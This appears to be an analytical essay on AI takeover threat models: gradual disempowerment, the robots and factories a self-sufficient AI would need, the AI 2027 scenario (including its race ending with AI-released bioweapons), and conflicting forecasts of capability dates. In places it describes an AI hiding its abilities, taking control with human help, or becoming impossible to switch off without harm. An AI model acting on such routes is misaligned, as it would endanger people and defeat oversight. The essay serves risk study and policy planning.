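Sienicki and Sienicki do not think people must approve every action. Strict limits on a system's actions, automatic monitoring and a rehearsed response can work better than a supervisor who approves decisions without understanding them. Automatic limits can also take effect before anyone knows what has gone wrong. What matters is whether people could take a job back in practice. Many hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail, and a government could similarly require power companies to practise running without AI.

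Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to organise these questions, but they provide no measurements and no threshold at which dependence becomes dangerous. They also stress that delegation often remains reversible. Still, their approach makes Hendrycks and colleagues' argument easier to test. Dependence is not yet irreversible if companies keep trained staff and regularly operate without AI, but the argument looks stronger if they stop because practising without AI has become too expensive.

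### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose influence even if no AI tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. AI could also produce more of the culture that shapes what people want, making it harder for them to organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce each other until people could no longer reverse them, even if each AI followed its developer's intentions.

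Gradual disempowerment requires little of the first capability, autonomy sustained by memory. No AI system has to pursue a year-long plan, because ordinary competition keeps the process going while each system handles short tasks. But complete disempowerment would still require capable robots to do much of the physical work, because a government that needs human nurses, builders and soldiers has a strong reason to listen to them.

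Critics object most strongly to the economic part. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic points out that people could stop earning wages and still own the companies, the land and the AI systems. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and owners receive 40. If full automation raises the total to 500 and AI systems earn no wages, all 500 go to human owners. People as a group are much richer, though anyone who owns nothing needs help from the owners or the state. The critic accepts that this could lead to an extreme concentration of power, but some people would still be in control.

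The same critic doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose control if their AI systems were truthful and on their side. These leaders would number only a few dozen, and their advisers could warn them. The critic guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. The critic says this figure comes from a couple of days' thought, so it is best read as a strong opinion. A commenter on a post about *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong raises a similar doubt, asking why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop the economy from building golden statues for AI while people starved.

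One of the paper's authors answers part of this objection in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also make binding threats before their rivals can, or reject a power-sharing deal because they fear its long-term effects. He isn't certain which would happen, and says his view depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Nobody has observed states with such diplomats, so there is little evidence on this.

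A different criticism is that the theory leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it exists.

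He is right that a long decline without serious opposition is unlikely. But resistance doesn't always slow a technology. One of Jedlička's own examples is the Manhattan Project, whose success persuaded the American government to spend more on military science. Fear of a rival's AI could have a similar effect. Protesters also have more power while employers still need them, so a movement that began after most people had lost their jobs might form too late to use strikes.

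This also weakens the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait to address the problem until it becomes clearer. They would learn more by waiting, and they might have better AI to help. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, taking work back would get harder in the meantime.

Some of these outcomes would not be AI takeovers. Control could pass to a few owners, or to nobody if competition led to an outcome that no person or AI had chosen. Some people would not object to a peaceful transfer of power to AI. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) on another forum, compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people regret. His argument concerns whether the change would be good and does not make it less likely.

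### Routes around robots and factories

An AI might also do without today's industry by inventing a replacement, such as the partly biological, self-copying machines that Cotra describes. In her account, very intelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop these machines. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

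A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals, which no factory can do. It weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so 60 doublings would turn one into a tonne of bacteria. At one doubling every three hours, that would take about a week, though real bacteria run out of food long before then. Bacteria show that fast self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could design one to repair a power line or do the work of an AI chip.

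Such machines could greatly reduce the number of people an AI needs at the start. Smith quotes a 2022 scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which an AI orders materials from commercial laboratories and gets one person to combine them without knowing who is behind the request. The plan depends on the AI's design working, with hardly any chance to test it first.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI systems much smarter than any person could discover radically new technology. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, while Lee thinks such discoveries could take decades.

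More intelligence would probably reduce the number of experiments more than the time each one takes. If developing the machines took 500 consecutive week-long rounds of testing, the work would last almost ten years. An AI that needed only 50 rounds would finish in under a year. Cotra's view is reasonable if better theory can replace most of the experiments, and Lee's is reasonable if each test reveals problems nobody could have predicted. Neither can cite a machine that settles the question. The possibility of such machines is a good reason not to call robots strictly necessary, but it is a poor basis for predicting a takeover soon.

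*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a possible takeover for readers who doubt that nanotech will work. An AI secretly gains power in one country through people it controls, then uses that country's resources to make robots that build more robots. The paper's estimate that this might take about a year seems far too short, since chip factories take years to build. But an AI could plausibly use people to gain control first and build the robots afterwards.

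### Extinction and control

An AI that wants to survive has a reason not to kill everyone before it can support itself, but this protects people only if it judges its own abilities correctly. An overconfident AI might kill everyone because it wrongly believes its robots can run the power grid, and then fail to keep itself running.

An AI could take control before its whole supply chain was automated. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI takes over capable robots, cripples humanity and then gradually rebuilds the infrastructure it needs. The robots would have to keep the power and cooling running from the start, but they could begin making chips later. If 9% of the processors failed each year, about 39% would still work after ten years, so the robots might have roughly a decade to master the whole process of making new ones. An AI that means to outlive humanity would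 therefore eventually need automated production, along with robots or some other technology that can do their work.

Controlling living people requires less. An AI would need enough autonomy to keep pursuing its aims and enforce its decisions, since a system that stopped whenever people stopped giving it instructions could not control them. It could do without capable robots and automated production if enough people obeyed it, or if those who wanted to resist could not switch it off without doing themselves unacceptable harm.

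## How far can predictions with dates be trusted?

A prediction that control will pass to AI by 2030 can be wrong even if control could pass to an AI that had autonomy, capable robots and automated production. Capable robots might not arrive until 2076, for example. The prediction can also come true even if those capabilities would not be enough. An AI might take control in 2029 because a government's soldiers fought for it, and nobody would then know whether an AI with robots and factories could have won without the soldiers.

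Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but they are much less definite about when it might arrive. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

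People also argue about dates when their claims could both be true. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told Cooper not to worry about that scenario. If the chance of extinction were 2%, Coxon would be right that it might happen, and Marcus's prediction that it won't would still probably be correct.

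### Cotra's and Lee's dates

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

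Their medians are therefore at least 40 years apart, although they are forecasting the same thing. The gap comes mostly from the physical side of the forecast. In their conversation, Cotra recalls Lee saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expects the necessary robots to be missing.

Lee bases his numbers on how late physical technologies have arrived, and he admits that this is hard to quantify. One of his examples is Waymo's software, which could handle 99% of cases ten years ago. People who tried to extrapolate to 99.99% found it very hard to predict how long that would take. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent in general. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

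Her post on the six milestones, published by Planned Obsolescence in April, gives some nearer dates. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Those dates are around 2028, 2030 and 2031. After that, she expected automating production to depend mainly on putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Combined with her January forecast, these dates leave about five years for that work.

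### The route to takeover in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario with dates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes events period by period and has two endings, a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group that wrote the scenario is now called the AI Futures Project.

In the story, an American company automates its programming and then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* summarises the next stage as AI automating the entire economy in only a year or two. In the race ending, the United States presses on for fear of losing to China. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It eventually finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle, and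 in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities.

Readers often merge the scenario's dates for the loss of human control and for extinction. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* places the loss of control at the end of 2027. Extinction comes about two and a half years later, after AI no longer needs people.

Kaveh disputes the second date. He says extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the extinction itself. He points out that in *AI 2027* the killing happens in 2030 because that is when construction reaches the places where people live. The date therefore depends on how fast factories can spread, and moving the material to build them takes a long time.

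Some arithmetic supports him. Industry that doubled every nine months, roughly the recent rate for AI hardware with human help, would grow about tenfold in the 30 months from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030. To grow a thousandfold, it would have to double every three months. A superintelligence might manage this with much better technology, but nobody has observed anything close to it in heavy industry. The objection is weaker against the 2027 date, because an AI could gain control long before it had covered an icecap.

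We could correctly predict when a technology will arrive and still not know whether AI or humans would win. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's fast technological progress for the sake of argument. But he thinks biological weapons would be far from certain to work, because a world that could build everything in the scenario would also have much better defences than today's.

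### Seven months of revisions

When the authors published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the years by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Suppose the chance of an event is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2030. MIRI describes the scenario similarly, with 2027 as the most likely year for loss of control and 2030 or 2031 as the median. It argues that surprises such as a war or strict regulation can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

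Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have kept moving their dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

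In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%. An August update from the AI Futures Project gave 70% to 90%, depending on what it counted. The update also listed failed predictions: China had not merged its AI projects into one, public concern had not risen in the chosen survey, and the leading companies had not secured themselves against criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

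The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

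They deserve credit for publishing all this, and the scoring shows that their story was closer to events than most people's expectations. But the November revision is a reason to be cautious about the new dates. In August, Kokotajlo had felt somewhat more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same answer. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate that his own model had given a probability below 4%. In the new forecast, several methods again agree, this time on dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and again they share much of their evidence. A single report influenced the forecast most, and Anthropic had redacted most of the report's key evidence.

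Since August the forecasters have also assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Before then, they hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention. They are now calling for an industry-wide pause, and if they got one, events in 2027 wouldn't test their forecast.

### What each forecast measures

Cotra warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, a change in its definition can easily double or triple someone's median estimate of the time remaining. She defines AI research as fully automated if losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. A forecaster who expects that slowdown to fall to 25% in three years and 5% in eight could honestly give either date for full automation, depending on the threshold used.

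Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also forecasts full automation of AI research. In 2026, it raised the probability of this happening by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, largely because AI had done very well on big programming jobs that software can check.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) changed his forecast more, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in areas where software can check the answer, such as mathematics, and what that progress implied for AI research.

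Two weeks later, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needed a plan either way. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

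A large panel gave much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's report. It also told them to assume that the event would happen this century, so the dates don't account for the chance that it happens later or never. The test is also demanding, because AI doesn't meet it until it beats these professionals in the last remaining occupation.

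Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
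| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel of experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if this century |
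| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median about 2076 |

Some of the disagreement in the table is real. The superhuman researcher that Kokotajlo and his co-authors predict is close to what Cotra calls parity in AI research. In April she guessed that parity was about four years away, while they now expect their superhuman researcher next year. The panel's and Patel's predictions are also much too far apart for definitions to explain the whole gap.

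But none of these people is predicting when humans will lose control. Christiano's forecast comes closest, but it is about what AI would be able to do. Several of the others cover only mental work. If AI surpassed every expert at that work in 2028, it would still need people for physical tasks such as replacing electrical transformers.

### Several conditions at once

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares the appeal of such stories to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Lifland agrees in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to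 be true, but says that working through a specific story is valuable even when that story is unlikely.

The argument about the three capabilities has the same structure, because a prediction that AI will have all of them by 2036 fails if any one is late. Suppose each has a 50% chance of arriving by then. The chance of all three is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if they are independent, and 50% if they always arrive together or not at all. If they are independent, each would need about a 79% chance of arriving on time for the chance of all three to reach 50%.

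The three developments are probably partly correlated, because progress in AI helps with all of them. Better models make better agents. They also control robots better, as GPT-6.2 Astra has shown, and they could help engineers design chip factories. Investors who see one of the three succeed will fund the others. A war over Taiwan or an international pause would delay all three at once.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress has a 50% chance of being fast, and each of the three capabilities is more likely to arrive by 2036 if it is. Whether progress is fast or slower, assume the capabilities arrive independently of each other. Each capability still has a 50% chance overall of arriving by 2036 in every row below.

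| Chance of each capability if progress is fast | If progress is slow | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 36.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Multiplying the separate chances may therefore give an estimate that is too low by a factor of two or three. But assuming equal chances is generous, because all three together can't be more likely than the least likely one. Someone who agreed with Lee and gave capable robots 5% would have to give all three together 5% or less, even if autonomy were certain.

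A takeover would require more than these capabilities. If there were a 26% chance that they would exist by 2036, and a one-in-five chance that AI would then go on to take control, the risk by this route would be about 5%. Other routes, including those that need fewer robots, would add to that risk. A 5% risk would be terrible, but it would not justify the prediction that "AI will take control by 2036".

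### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks outrageously wrong dates come from jumping between four processes that run at different speeds.

1. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first computational models of neurons date from 1943, and deep neural networks took over image labelling in 2012.
2. Hype can build within months. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco advertised "AI agents", and about a year later it was hard to find AI advertising on a bus that was about anything else.
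3. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and its free descendant Linux came to dominate only decades later.
4. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale, as it did with electricity in the home and container shipping.

Brooks complains that people see a laboratory result, which belongs to the first process, and announce a date for the fourth. Self-sufficient AI would have to reshape only the part of the economy that sustains AI. But it would still need the third process, and Brooks and Cotra disagree about how hard that is. Cotra calls it mainly a matter of rolling out AI and making enough machines, while Brooks calls it orders of magnitude harder than getting a product to work for its first few dozen customers.

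The time deployment takes can matter more than the date of any breakthrough. Suppose AI that can do every job in its own supply chain first exists in 2031. AI would become self-sufficient in 2033 if deployment takes two years, or in 2051 if it takes 20. If the breakthrough came two years sooner, the second date would only move to 2049.

Brooks's estimate of 20 years for software already looks too long. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. His record on machines is better. In January 2018 he predicted that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. He also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He predicted that no robot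 would help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and there is still no reliable demonstration of even one.

Brooks scores his own predictions, and he counted several of these as correct before their dates had arrived. Predictions that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year also favour a pessimist, because they count as correct however late the thing happens. But some of his predictions now look too optimistic. Two of them, for 2030 and 2035, concern robot products that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He says there is a real risk that both will prove too optimistic, because nobody has shown such a robot even in a laboratory.

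### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about software have gone wrong in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

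The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Marcus had dismissed a bolder forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy".

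Todd's other results are less dramatic, but the forecasts were also too low. In 2025 he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, on METR's measure, and models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

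These misses were not independent, however. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many forecasts, including his, assumed a pace between the slower and faster trends, but the faster trend continued. When forecasters share a wrong guess about a trend, a dozen missed targets are closer to one mistake than to twelve. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected that guess at the end of 2025. Anyone who now moves every forecast earlier because the old ones were too late may be correcting an error that the forecasters have already fixed.

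### From software to factories

Nearly all the predictions Todd scored were about software or what people paid for it. The closest to a test of the physical economy was whether AI would have had large effects on output and employment by now. Most forecasters said no, Todd agreed with them, and they were right, even though over the same months they underestimated what AI could do.

Software can be tested and distributed faster than hardware, which helps explain the difference. An AI company can try a change to a program thousands of times in a day, mark the results automatically and send the improved version to every customer overnight. A company that improves a robot's elbow has to make the new elbow, test it until it wears out and fit it to each robot. Forecasters who underestimated progress in software have not shown how well they can predict progress in robotics, where people such as Lee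 and Brooks have seen forecasts fail because they expected progress too soon.

The record carries over in part, because robots also run on software, and their control programs could improve as unexpectedly as AI mathematics did. The mathematicians' surprise is also a reason to be wary of confident claims about how hard something is. Cotra goes further and expects AI researchers to shorten the physical work itself, by learning from fewer examples and designing better machines. That is plausible for design but much less plausible for digging a mine.

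Some of these forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027. By then, Erdil expects AI to control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If only Erdil is right, that would fit a world in which robots improve steadily without an intelligence explosion to speed up their progress. If superintelligence did arrive but mines and factories still took decades to automate, Brooks would have been right about the pace of physical automation, which matters most for AI self-sufficiency.

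### Planning by capability or by date

A government could avoid relying on any of these dates by tying its plans to what AI systems have been shown to do. For example, it might require the owner of a chip factory to keep a trained human crew in reserve once AI can run the factory for a month without staff. Cotra and Lee could both support such a rule, though she would expect it to take effect 40 years earlier than he would. If progress stalled, the rule would not take effect. It would apply sooner, without another debate about forecasts, if progress was faster than anyone expected.

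The plan works only if people see the sign and have time to act on it. On METR's recent trend, the length of the tasks agents can complete grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a law took two years to pass, agents would by then be able to handle tasks about a hundred times as long as they could when work on the law began. Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within a year. If she is right, a government that began drafting rules at parity would probably finish too late.

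Some signs may also be hard to see. AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because companies keep their strongest models private and may redact the evidence. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to hide what it could do. Cotra says safety measures should not wait until self-sufficiency is obvious.

Physical signs are easier to watch. A mine or power station is hard to hide, and building one takes long enough for people to respond. Basing plans on observed capability therefore works better for robots and automated production than for software, but it would give little protection against an AI that took control with human help before the factories were ready.

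A lower threshold gives more time but causes more false alarms. A government that restricted AI whenever agents passed some modest test would give up real benefits, and people might start ignoring its warnings after a few false alarms. Forecasts can help even when their dates are unreliable. Training reserve crews and securing AI companies against theft take years and are useful under almost any forecast, so a modest probability is enough reason to start. Restrictions that sacrifice large benefits can wait until AI reaches a specified capability, provided someone has already written the rules. It is a discouraging precedent that the security *AI 2027* had expected by mid-2026 was not in place on time, even though the models arrived nearly on schedule.
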